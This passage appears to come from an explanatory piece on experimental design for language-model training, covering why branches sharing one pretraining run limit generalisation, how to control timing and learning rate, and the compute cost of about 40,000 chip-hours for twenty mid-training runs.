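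Researchers could learn little about pretraining in general from those repeats, because all of A's branches share one pretraining run, much as littermates share parents. They would need several checkpoints of each kind to learn whether B's type of pretraining is usually better. To study timing, they could train earlier copies of A and B on the same mathematics, keeping the learning rate and the amount of later training the same. To see how long the effects last, they could test every branch repeatedly during post-training.

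Mid-training took roughly 2,000 chip-hours for each of Tice and colleagues' models. At that rate, the basic experiment's 20 runs would take about 40,000 chip-hours, plus post-training. That is about as much as training two of those models from scratch.
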